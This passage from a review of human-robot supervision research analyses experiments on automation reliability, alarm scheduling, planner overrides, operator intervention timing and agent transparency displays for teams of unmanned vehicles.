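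Planning the missing routes could also have taken time from the search for insurgents. Chen and Barnes doubted that this explained the gap and blamed the constant watching instead, since participants who had to plan eight routes themselves did not find significantly fewer insurgents than those who planned two. Their argument is reasonable, but with ten people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

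False alarms did little visible harm, probably because participants could easily check RoboLeader's proposals. Every real event put a coloured square on the map, and a false alarm did not. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, the displays were on two separate monitors, which made checking harder, and people with good attentional control complied less with a system prone to false alarms. But the RoboLeader experiment had no group with an error-free agent or with no agent, so it can't show how much false alarms harmed performance compared with either. The route score also doesn't measure how many unnecessary detours participants accepted.

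The route scores also suggest that people caught a smaller share of the agent's misses when it missed less. At 90 percent reliability, participants with the miss-prone agent edited an average of 7.6 of the ten routes, although RoboLeader had proposed eight edits. Participants in the false-alarm groups dealt with nearly every proposal. If those in the miss-prone group did the same, they rarely caught either of the two events that RoboLeader missed. At 60 percent reliability, participants edited about 6.6 routes although RoboLeader had proposed only two edits, so they must have caught more than half of its eight misses.

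Chen and Barnes did not make this calculation, and it depends on participants having accepted most proposals. But the result is consistent with complacency, since the group whose agent was usually right had less reason to keep looking. The researchers had warned all participants which error to expect, describing RoboLeader as "fairly but not always reliable" at the higher reliability level and "not always reliable" at the lower. Operators without such a warning might catch even fewer misses.

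Attentional control made the most difference when RoboLeader had the highest miss rate. In the miss-prone group with 60 percent reliability, participants who rated their own attentional control highly edited 73 percent of the routes, compared with 60 percent for those who rated it lower. At 90 percent reliability, both edited 76 percent. Attentional control made no significant difference to route editing when RoboLeader was prone to false alarms. Each group had only ten members, so these comparisons involve about five people on each side.

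With the miss-prone agent, people with poor attentional control did worse across the tasks, which suggests that they were less able to spot a new square on the map while busy with other things. If so, telling them to check more often would not help much. Chen and Barnes also considered whether these participants had saved effort by leaving more to the agent, but found no gain on their other tasks.

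In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a 2011 Army report on the experiment, Chen, Barnes and Kenny instead stress that attentional control affected performance on the gauge and question tasks more than on the route and insurgent tasks. The conference paper, the Army report and the journal article all describe the same experiment.

### One alarm at a time

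An agent may also hold back correct alerts so that the operator deals with one robot at a time. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues treat the robots that need help as jobs in a queue and the operator as the person who serves them. If operators lose no efficiency when the software chooses which robot they turn to, designers can use the rules that speed up other queues.

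A standard rule is to do the shortest job first. Suppose three robots need repairs that take 10, 20 and 60 seconds. If the operator starts with the shortest, the robots wait 0, 10 and 30 seconds, an average of about 13. If the operator starts with the longest, they wait 0, 60 and 80 seconds, an average of about 47. The operator works for 90 seconds either way. However, if new short jobs keep arriving, the robot with the long repair may wait indefinitely. If the display shows only one alarm at a time, the operator won't know that this robot is waiting.

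Lewis and colleagues first compared three displays in a simulated search of an office building. Thirty participants each directed six robots for 15 minutes with no alarms, with a list of all alarms, and with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. In the last condition, the next alarm appeared only after the participant had fixed the current robot or switched it off as beyond repair. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered.

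Participants found about as many victims and reported similar workloads with each display, but hiding all but one alarm seems to have slowed them down. Delays in noticing failed robots added up to 933 seconds with the full list, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was significant. Participants with the full list were also quicker to turn to a robot that had a victim in view. Robots went without attention for 1,887 seconds with single alarms and 1,629 with no alarms.

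The researchers gave another 30 participants eight robots with failures that took different lengths of time to fix, such as a frozen camera or a robot stuck against an obstacle. They compared the full list with single alarms in order of arrival and single alarms with the shortest job first. Participants again found about as many victims with each display. They overlooked 15 victims with the full list, 13 with the shortest job first and 11 with alarms in order of arrival. But with alarms in order of arrival, they also marked more victims where there were none and took longest to mark a victim after selecting a robot. In the previous experiment, marking had been slowest with the full list.

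Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, which appears to describe the same experiment, concluded that software could schedule an operator's attention effectively, because showing the shortest job first had matched the best display on every measure except overlooked victims. Lewis and colleagues were more disappointed, because the shortest-job rule did not beat the full list. In theory it should have, unless participants were already following that rule themselves.

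They suggested that people switch less efficiently when they cannot choose when to switch or what to switch to. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a further analysis of such experiments, Lewis, Chien and colleagues again report that guiding operators to a demonstrably better choice of robot did not improve performance. The results are compatible with both conclusions, because showing one alarm at a time did no great damage but also did not bring the gain that queueing theory predicts. That prediction alone is therefore not a good enough reason to give up the full list of alarms.

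All these alarms were correct. Chien and colleagues also compared the full list with the shortest-job queue when alarms were 90 or 50 percent reliable, and the two displays again performed equally well. At 90 percent reliability, operators fixed a larger share of the failures and turned to them sooner, but reported higher workload.

That looks like the opposite of the RoboLeader experiment, in which lower reliability raised workload. The kind of error may explain the difference. In the same comparison, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, simulated unreliability by leaving some robot failures undetected. With fewer alerts, participants had fewer repairs to do, and some may not have known that a robot had stopped. RoboLeader's users knew that they had to look for missed events, so more misses meant more work for them. A drop in workload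 after an alert filter is installed might therefore mean only that operators know about fewer problems.

Chien and colleagues found in the 2018 article that the shortest-job queue gave stable performance at both reliability levels. They also used a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of actions, to look for differences that might not show up in the scores. For instance, an operator may switch off a robot because it has finished or because it can't do the job, and the logs record the same click. The model showed fundamental differences in how people worked with the two displays and the two reliability levels, so similar scores don't prove that operators supervised the robots in the same way.

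### A ranked list for a drone search

An agent can also show the operator every alert and recommend which to handle first. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, built for an operator who searches for missing people with six simulated drones.

The drones do some filtering before the agent ranks anything. Image-recognition software searches each drone's video for people and gives each possible sighting a confidence score. If the score passes a high threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it passes only a low threshold, the drone scans the spot again and sends a temporary alert. The drone then dismisses the sighting unless the new scan raises the score. The operator can change both thresholds and the drones' speed and altitude.

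The agent learned from recordings of people who had done the search without its advice. Barr and colleagues had only a few good recordings, apparently eight, so they used them to generate about 1,000 artificial ones. To do this, they changed some of a person's actions and reran the simulation, using that person's average speed and accuracy to imitate how they handled alerts. They then trained a model to predict how well a search would go from any situation.

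During a mission, the agent repeatedly lists actions the operator could take, such as checking a sighting, freeing a stuck drone or raising a threshold. It estimates the situation each action would lead to and uses the model to score that situation. It then shows the operator the three best actions as advice, unless the model predicts that they would do harm. When actions tie, the agent puts checks of possible sightings first, starting with the sighting that has the highest confidence. The operator can ignore the advice.

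Barr and colleagues recruited 40 people in two batches. Most worked in technology or studied computer science, and all had some experience with video games. The first batch searched without the agent and supplied the training data. The second batch seems to have had about 20 people. Each completed two 20-minute searches with the agent and two without it, and half started with the agent. They all earned 15 cents for each target they found.

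With the agent, participants found 20 percent more targets, and the drones covered 26.2 percent more of the search area. The result was strong for area (p = 0.002) but weaker for targets, because the p-value of 0.04 for targets came from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. Participants thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it, but nobody tested them with more than six.

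Workload averaged 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without it, and the difference was not significant. This is consistent with Barr and colleagues' prediction that the agent would not add to the operator's workload, though a study of this size could have missed a small increase.

Better handling of alerts may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the agent also advised on search settings and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Participants with the agent changed the settings 6.75 times on average, against 2.25 times without it, and 4.25 of those changes came directly from its advice. Changing a threshold or an altitude affects how much ground the drones cover. In a test on the recordings, the model sometimes advised raising the thresholds but never lowering them. Higher thresholds mean fewer interruptions and more ground covered, but also a greater chance that a drone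 will pass over a person without alerting the operator.

### When the agent's alerts come first

Participants preferred to handle alerts that appeared in the agent's advice. This preference helps when operators have more alerts than they have time to handle and the agent ranks them well, because some alerts will have to wait anyway. It also does little harm if the remaining alerts stay on the screen and can safely wait.

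Some of the drones' alerts could not wait, so a low-confidence sighting further down may expire unseen while the operator works through the agent's three suggestions. Most such sightings may be rocks or branches. Barr and colleagues cite work by Manzini and Murphy showing that software with good benchmark scores mistook such objects for people in a real wilderness search, but also failed to recognise actual people. A low-confidence sighting may therefore be a real person, and an operator who never opens it won't learn of the mistake.

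The operator may also have information that the agent can't use. Barr and colleagues' agent can't interpret the intelligence messages that arrive during a search. If the operator learns from a message that the missing hikers were last seen by a lake, a faint sighting there deserves attention before a clearer one elsewhere. The agent would still rank the clearer sighting higher, so the operator has to depart from the list.

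A ranking of alerts also leaves out robots that send none. Barr and colleagues partly addressed this by having the agent look for drones that have stopped making progress without reporting a fault. But a drone with a dirty lens might fly its whole route without recognising anyone, and the alert list would not distinguish it from a drone searching an empty field.

The study counted targets and area for the whole team, and both totals can rise while one drone goes unwatched. Measuring how long each robot goes without attention, as Lewis and colleagues did, would help detect this.

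Participants still handled many alerts that the agent had not recommended. Barr and colleagues attribute this to the agent's calculations, which delayed each update of the list by a few seconds. The delay may have kept participants in the habit of looking at the other alerts, and a faster agent would give them less reason to do so.

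## When operators overrule a good planner

Operators can also waste time and perform worse by overriding an agent that is doing well. Researchers at MIT studied this form of under-reliance with OPS-USERS, a simulation in which one operator and an automated planner schedule four unmanned vehicles together. The planner's schedules were good but not the best possible, so an operator could improve them or make them worse.

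### How OPS-USERS divides the work

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes a team of two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The team searches an area for moving targets, tracks those it finds and destroys the hostile ones. Only the operator can identify a target or approve a weapon launch.

The operator approves a list of tasks in order of priority, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves using a market-based method called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each vehicle bids more for tasks it is well placed to do, and the vehicles exchange bids until they agree on a winner for each task. For example, if the boat can reach a suspicious ship in two minutes and a drone needs five, the boat bids more and gets the task, other things being equal. If the boat then has to return to base for fuel,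 the drone can take over without asking the operator.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) describe the practical advantages of this arrangement in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. The vehicles can carry on with the last approved plan if they lose contact with the operator, and planning continues if any one vehicle fails. But the operator can no longer send a particular vehicle to a particular place.

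The operator works mainly from a map of the vehicles, targets and search tasks, with a timeline and a chat window for orders and intelligence. When the planner finds a better schedule, a "replan" button turns green and an alert sounds. The button opens a second screen that compares the current and proposed schedules by the area the vehicles would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do.

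On that screen, the operator can drag a task the planner left out into the schedule. The planner tries to fit it in and shows the consequences, and the operator then accepts the result or keeps the old schedule. Some versions also let the operator change how much weight the planner gives to different goals. The operator can create a search task from the map at any time to send the team to look in a chosen spot.

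### What the prompts cost

The planner could produce a new schedule within seconds, but someone has to look at each one, so designers must decide how often to prompt the operator. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, prompted participants to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could also open the comparison screen whenever they liked.

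More frequent prompts raised workload and made the team perform worse because they left operators less time to identify targets, read messages and approve launches. As a hypothetical example, if an operator needed 15 seconds to compare two schedules at each prompt, a prompt every 30 seconds would take up half of their time, and a prompt every 120 seconds would take up an eighth.

At least a third of the participants ignored the intervals at which the planner prompted them, and those prompted every 120 seconds generally asked for another schedule sooner. According to Clare and colleagues, participants who worked with the prompts performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. About 35 percent of participants said the planner frustrated them.

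The researchers chose the prompting interval, so the experiment is good evidence that frequent prompts do harm. It is weaker evidence that ignoring the prompts does harm, because participants chose whether to follow them. Someone who has already lost track of the mission may press the replan button more often as a result. Participants who followed the prompts may also have differed from the start from those who didn't. Cummings and colleagues found that people with video game experience collaborated more with the planner and did better, and that poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards drones.

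Ignoring a prompt is also different from rejecting a good schedule. The researchers counted a replan each time an operator opened the schedule comparison, whether or not the operator accepted the new schedule. These participants were overruling the planner's timing, and the replan counts don't measure how often they rejected schedules they should have accepted.

One remedy for operators who dislike the planner's timing is to let them set it. Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between the planner's prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off. Each person carried out three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All but two people changed the interval at least once, but the starting value influenced them. The average interval was 65 seconds in missions that started at 30 seconds and 102 seconds in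 missions that started at 120.

Missions that started with faster prompts again went worse, even though participants were free to slow them down. The dial helped people moderate their workload, but it did not help them find the best interval for the mission.

That best interval may depend on which goal matters most. Maere, Clare and Cummings appear to report the same experiment in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. They found that the team destroyed more targets but tracked them less well when there was more replanning.

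### What the planner leaves out

The best argument for overruling a planner is that it works towards a fixed objective. As Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, such algorithms typically consider only the variables that their designers identified and weighted in advance. In OPS-USERS, the operator had to act on messages that arrived in a chat window. Some gave new rules of engagement, which came every five minutes and changed which goals mattered most, and others revealed whether an unidentified target was hostile.

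The vehicles' search method also favored good locations nearby and could leave a remote part of the map unvisited. An operator who noticed the gap could create a search task there.

Clare measured how much operators added by comparing their missions with an "obedient human" mission, which showed what the automation achieved without a person actively guiding it. The robots covered 56.2 percent of the area in that mission. Clare recruited 48 students and researchers at MIT, most of them presumably new to such work, and each carried out two 20-minute missions. Their missions covered 63.0 percent on average, and the best covered 85.0 percent.

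Operators usually improved the search, but in 16 of the 96 missions, about one in six, the team covered less ground than it did with the obedient human, who went along with the planner. These were not necessarily all cases of harmful overruling, because area was only one of the goals, and an operator who keeps vehicles following known targets has fewer left to search with.

In an earlier experiment with 30 participants, Clare compared the 11 missions that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. In the best missions, operators created more search tasks and requested new schedules more often, but spent less time examining each one. They were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules. They seem to have helped by correcting the planner on where to search, then quickly accepting or rejecting each new schedule.

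Frequent replanning was associated with good results in this earlier experiment and bad results in the prompting experiment, perhaps because the operators had different amounts of other work. Participants in the earlier experiment were busy about 60 percent of the time at the start of a mission and 30 percent by the end, while those in the prompting experiment had a much heavier load. An operator with time to spare can look at another schedule without neglecting other work. But this comparison is also between people who chose their own way of working, so it can't prove that copying the best operators would make the others better.

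Operators probably objected to some of the planner's choices because they didn't know everything it took into account. In the 48-person experiment, 35 percent of participants wrote that they had wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choices. Clare suggested that the planner may have been accounting for a vehicle's fuel, speed or capabilities when participants were not. If the nearest drone is about to run out of fuel, it makes sense to send one from further away, but this looks like a mistake to an operator who hasn't checked the fuel. The operator can't easily tell this case from one where the planner has left something out.

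Letting operators change the planner's objective deals with part of the problem. In Clare's account of the research, this flexibility reduced workload and improved operators' awareness and their opinion of the planner, but did not significantly change mission performance. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who could pick only one objective at a time did better on individual goals such as finding targets, but sometimes broke the rules of engagement.

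### Lowering trust on purpose

If the best operators were less satisfied with the planner, perhaps training people to trust it less would improve their results. Clare tested this in the 48-person experiment, using a method psychologists call priming. After training, a third of the participants read six favourable comments about the planner from earlier users, a third read six unfavourable ones, and the rest read none.

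Clare had built a computer model of how trust affects an operator's behaviour. It predicted in advance that the team would cover 68.6 percent of the area after unfavourable comments and 60.3 percent after favourable ones, because distrustful operators would step in more often.

The favourable comments raised trust before the missions began. People who had read them rated their trust about 21 percent higher than those who had read the unfavourable comments, which did not lower trust significantly compared with reading nothing. By the end of the experiment, the groups' trust no longer differed significantly. Across all participants, priming made no significant difference to the area covered (p = 0.98).

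The unfavourable comments may have done harm. In 14 missions, a participant destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it, and 11 of those missions were carried out by the group that had read the unfavourable comments. This group was also slower to answer two of the questions sent by chat. Clare thought they most likely had less attention to spare and missed or misread the rules. Each person carried out two missions, so fewer than 14 people may have been responsible, but the imbalance is large enough to take seriously. The comments did not improve the search on average, and a commander would be unlikely to accept more wrongful attacks even if they had.

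The predicted benefit appeared only among the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments replanned more often, created more search tasks and covered 66.0 percent of the area, compared with 59.6 percent for those who had read favourable ones. Among people who played less, the comments affected trust but not behaviour. Clare proposed that gamers tended to trust the planner too much at first, and that the unfavourable comments corrected this.

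Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reported the gap as a 10 percent improvement and concluded that priming had a substantial effect on performance. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The comparison was between groups of five and six gamers, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086), and came from dividing up the participants after the main test had found no significant effect. The result justifies a larger experiment with gamers, but it doesn't justify teaching operators to distrust their planner.

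A second attempt to make people intervene more also failed. Half of the participants saw a line on the screen showing how much ground the strongest earlier operators had covered, and the other half saw a line for the weakest. Those shown the higher line covered no more ground than the others, but 79 percent of them later wrote that they had felt pressure or frustration, compared with 13 percent of the others. Telling operators that they are falling behind is of little use if they don't know which change would help.

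### Stepping in too early

The MIT experiments recorded whether people intervened more or less, but a supervisor also has to decide when to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when a person should interrupt a robot that can often manage alone. They had 27 people supervise one simulated robot as it explored tunnels by itself. There was no mediating agent and no team, so fan-out was not a factor.

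Each participant watched the robot in four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot up to that moment. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from the intervention and compared how much ground the robot covered with how much it covered when left alone.

The 11 novices stepped in earliest, usually when the robot stopped or came close to an obstacle. The 11 participants with some robotics experience and the five with a lot of experience waited longer, giving the robot time to free itself. The robot covered more ground with their interventions than with the novices', which brought no significant improvement over leaving the robot alone.

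The experienced group did better partly because they waited and partly because they pointed the robot away from where it had got stuck. Less experienced participants often faced it the wrong way and sent it on detours. In the first tunnel, novices and the middle group directed it into a narrow passage it would struggle to get through.

In the third tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than after people intervened. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long, already explored tunnel over a short unexplored one. Only a few participants spotted and corrected that mistake. Earlier interruptions redirected the robot while it was still making good progress.

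Confidence was a poor guide to who should intervene. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 and the most experienced group at 6.8, while the middle group, whose interventions were better than the novices', rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 people answered this question, but the result illustrates a problem with the rule that operators should intervene only when they are more likely than the agent to be right, because the people who most need the rule may be the worst at applying it.

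The study's results are tentative. The most experienced group had only five members, some of whom knew this simulator well, so their advantage may come more from familiarity with the robot than from general skill. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Because participants could intervene only once per tunnel, a novice who acted too soon had no chance to correct the mistake, a chance real supervisors often have.

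Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to decide when it needed any. Jiang and colleagues recommend adapting these requests to the operator, with more guidance for novices and fewer interruptions for experts. Requests would help when the robot can detect that it is stuck, but probably not in a case like the third tunnel, where the robot kept moving after choosing the wrong way.

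## Showing the agent's plan, reasons and uncertainty: the IMPACT studies

Operators in OPS-USERS could not easily tell a mistake by the planner from a good choice they did not understand. The most studied remedy is transparency, the degree to which the agent shows its plan, reasons, expectations and uncertainty. With enough of this information, an operator could check what the agent took into account without redoing the planning.

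### What the agent can show

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of the same name (SAT), which many later experiments have used. The model divides what an agent can show into three levels, which correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 covers its projected outcomes, the plan's chances of success and the uncertainty in these projections.

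An agent can show any of these levels without the others. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, quotes sample messages from a display that recommended a drone called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther. This table paraphrases them as if they all belonged to one search for a missing man, with an invented message for level 1:

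| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1: plan | Plan A sends Hawk and Panther to search for the man. |
| 2: reasons | Hawk is the fastest drone. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both search well where visibility is poor. A panel shows how much weight the agent gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. |
| 3: projected outcome | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly along the base road. The panel also shows how well each plan should do on time, fuel, capability and coverage. |
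| 3: uncertainty | The length of the search is uncertain. The agent assumes that the vehicles will find the man quickly. |

The last row could change the operator's decision because it shows, as the first three rows don't, that the agent assumed a short search. If the operator has just learned that the man is hiding, the search may take hours, and vehicles with more fuel would be a safer choice.

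An agent can also give reasons without text. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger if the vehicle can reach the target sooner and fainter if it is poorly equipped for the job. An operator who saw a large, faint icon could tell at a glance why the agent did not send the nearest vehicle.

Chen and colleagues expected workload to increase with transparency because operators would have more to read. A display could offset some of this by doing calculations for them. They did not expect trust to always rise. An operator who learns from the display that an agent is unreliable should trust it less, so a higher trust rating is not in itself a good result.

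### A choice between two plans

IMPACT, short for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, was a US Department of Defense project to help one person direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. As in American football, the operator calls "plays", which are templates for common jobs such as scouting a route with a given number of drones and ground vehicles. The software works out the details. The agent can also recommend a play.

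Two experiments tested how much an agent like this should show. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reported the first, and *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reported the follow-up. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the developers of the SAT model, the participants were college students and the agent was a simulation that the researchers could quickly reconfigure. The results therefore show how novices respond to different displays, not how well the IMPACT planner works.

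Participants defended a base with two drones, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before each mission, they monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered for the task. The agent then offered two plans, Plan A as its recommendation and Plan B as a backup. Participants had to weigh the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan against what the commander wanted.

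In three of every eight missions, Plan B was better than the plan the agent recommended, because the agent lacked information available to the participant, such as a change in the commander's intent. The agent was right 62.5 percent of the time, below Wickens and Dixon's threshold of about 70 percent for useful automation. Every condition included the agent, so the experiments can compare displays but can't show whether participants would have done better without it.

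Rejecting bad advice was also easier than it would be in the field. Participants had only two plans to choose from, so anyone who rejected the worse one automatically got the better one. In the field, an operator can rightly reject the agent's plan but replace it with another bad one, which Chen and colleagues list as a possible outcome.

Mercado and colleagues compared three displays: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons, projected outcomes and uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues gave reasons in all three of their conditions, projected outcomes in two, and uncertainty in one of those two.

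| Measure | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances of Plan A | Higher with reasons than with the plan alone | Higher with the full display than with reasons alone |
| Correct rejections of Plan A | Higher with reasons than with the plan alone | Higher with the full display than with reasons alone |
| Response time | No significant difference | Longer with the full display than with reasons alone |
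| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust in the agent's decisions | Rose with transparency | Highest with projected outcomes but no uncertainty |
| Usability | Rated highest with the full display | Rated lowest with the full display |

### Reasons helped more clearly than uncertainty

The best-supported finding is that people accept good plans more often when the agent gives its reasons. Bhaskara reports that, when given reasons, participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment accepted Plan A in 87 percent of the missions where it was the better plan. That was 11 percentage points more than when they saw the plan alone, which implies a rate of about 76 percent without reasons. Adding projected outcomes and uncertainty raised the acceptance rate to 89 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

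The increase in correct rejections is just as important, because it shows that participants became better at telling the agent's good plans from its bad ones. If the reasons had only made the agent more persuasive, participants would have accepted more of both. The kind of mistake the agent made probably helped. It went wrong when it lacked information that the participant had, and a list of its reasons makes such a gap easier to spot. For example, if the commander sends a message asking for a quiet approach and the agent's reasons are all about speed, the operator has good grounds to choose Plan B.

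The effect of showing uncertainty is less clear. Participants in both experiments made the most correct decisions with the full display, and the 2018 review concludes that operators benefit from knowing what the agent is unsure about. But Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty and projected outcomes together. Stowers and colleagues added them one at a time, yet the significant improvement they found was between the full display and the display with reasons alone. Those displays differ in both, so the improvement could have come from either.

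Showing uncertainty had a clearer effect on what participants thought of the display. In the follow-up, they rated usability highest when the agent showed projected outcomes and lowest when it showed uncertainty too. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper on designing such an interface, also reports that usability seemed to fall and performance to rise when the agent showed uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Operators may dislike seeing the agent's uncertainty and still make better decisions because of it, so designers shouldn't choose a display by its ratings alone.

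The two experiments produced different results for usability, trust and response time, perhaps partly because the researchers changed the interface. Mercado and colleagues put much of the information in a pie chart and marked uncertainty with a see-through wedge and vehicle icon, and with messages such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Stowers and colleagues moved the information to a separate area below the map and relied mainly on text and sliding scales. They also measured trust as it developed over the experiment, while Mercado and colleagues' trust results came from a questionnaire after the first block of missions.

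These experiments measured decisions but did not measure understanding, even though transparency is supposed to solve the problem of lost understanding. Only one of the five experiments Bhaskara reviewed measured situation awareness. In that study, Selkowitz and colleagues showed participants the status of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood and predicted the robot's behaviour better when they saw projected outcomes as well as reasons, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. The study supports the IMPACT displays only indirectly, because supervising one robot is much simpler than supervising a mixed team of six vehicles.

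### A larger experiment in Australia

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) is a useful check on the IMPACT results because its experiment used a similar task with a larger sample and many more decisions. Each of the 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. In each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles.

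Choosing a vehicle required arithmetic. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and each mission weighted these scores differently. Conditions such as rain changed some of the scores. The agent recommended one vehicle and was right in 75 percent of missions. In the rest, it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both.

With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the agent gave each score. With high transparency, they also saw bar charts of the scores it had calculated, the conditions it had included and which vehicle it rated better on each score. Because high transparency combined reasons with projected outcomes, the experiment can't separate their effects. The agent's mistakes appeared in the charts, so participants could find them by comparing the charts with the map. In a tenth of the missions where the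 recommendation was right, the charts contained a harmless mistake, so finding a mistake wasn't enough to justify rejecting the recommendation.

With high transparency, participants accepted good advice more often, made correct decisions faster, and gave higher trust and usability ratings. High transparency did not change how often they rejected bad advice.

The researchers also reported that high transparency made participants more biased towards agreeing with the agent. That could sound as if they accepted more bad advice, but the measure doesn't require it. The researchers used two scores from signal detection theory:

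sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice that the participant accepts, F is the share of wrong advice accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the participant is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to agree. If H rises from 80 to 90 percent while F stays at 30 percent, d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81 and c falls from −0.16 to −0.38. The participant is then more accurate and more biased towards agreeing, but accepts no more wrong advice. The experiment's results followed this pattern, though in some other experiments participants accepted more wrong advice when given more detail.

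Mercado and colleagues found that transparency improved correct rejections. The Australian experiment did not find this, possibly because it involved a different kind of error. IMPACT participants could reject a plan because of a message they had read. The Australian participants had to find a mistake in the agent's arithmetic, using charts that were mostly right and that saved them from doing the sums themselves.

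The benefit of transparency may also depend on how reliable the agent is. The 2024 article describes an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), who told participants beforehand how reliable the agent was. Transparency improved correct rejections only when the agent was less reliable. Gegoff and colleagues thought that people might not have examined the display closely when they expected the agent to be right. If so, transparency is least useful for catching the rare errors of a highly reliable agent.

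### Why a confidence label did not help

About half of the Australian participants also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90 percent and 60 percent, respectively. The labels were accurate and appeared equally often, so the agent's overall reliability was 75 percent.

The group with labels did no better than the group without them, although participants did pay attention to the labels. When the agent was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, took longer and reported higher workload. They did not get significantly better at telling good advice from bad, even with high transparency.

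Part of the reason is that advice with a 60 percent chance of being right is still better than the alternative, so a participant who rejected all of it would be wrong 60 times out of 100. The label could help only by prompting participants to check the reasons more carefully, but it seems to have made them warier without making their checks more accurate.

A confidence label is more useful if low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong, because the operator can then reject the advice on the label alone. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft with an aid that was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Rejecting all low-confidence advice would have been right three times out of four, though pilots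 who did this also rejected some good advice.

### The cost in time and workload

Neither IMPACT experiment found a significant rise in workload, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected in 2014. Participants rated their workload after each block of missions, so the ratings may not reflect a short period of overload. Operators who can take longer over a decision may also not find it more demanding. In the follow-up, participants took longer with the full display but did not report higher workload.

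The extra time matters more when the operator has to make decisions more often. In a hypothetical example, an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a plan and the full display adds 5. With one plan a minute, the operator's busy time rises from 33 to 42 percent, which may hardly be noticeable. With three plans a minute, the operator is busy all the time even without the full display. Adding it creates 75 seconds of work every minute, so plans start to queue. The IMPACT participants chose between two plans for one mission at a time, which is closer to the case with one plan a minute.

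The Australian experiment is a stronger test of time pressure, because participants had 25 seconds for each of their 200 decisions and rated their workload after every one. Workload was slightly lower with high transparency, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had predicted. The bar charts probably explain this, because they showed the results of calculations that participants would otherwise have had to do themselves. Adding statements about uncertainty to a display gives the operator more to read without saving any calculation.

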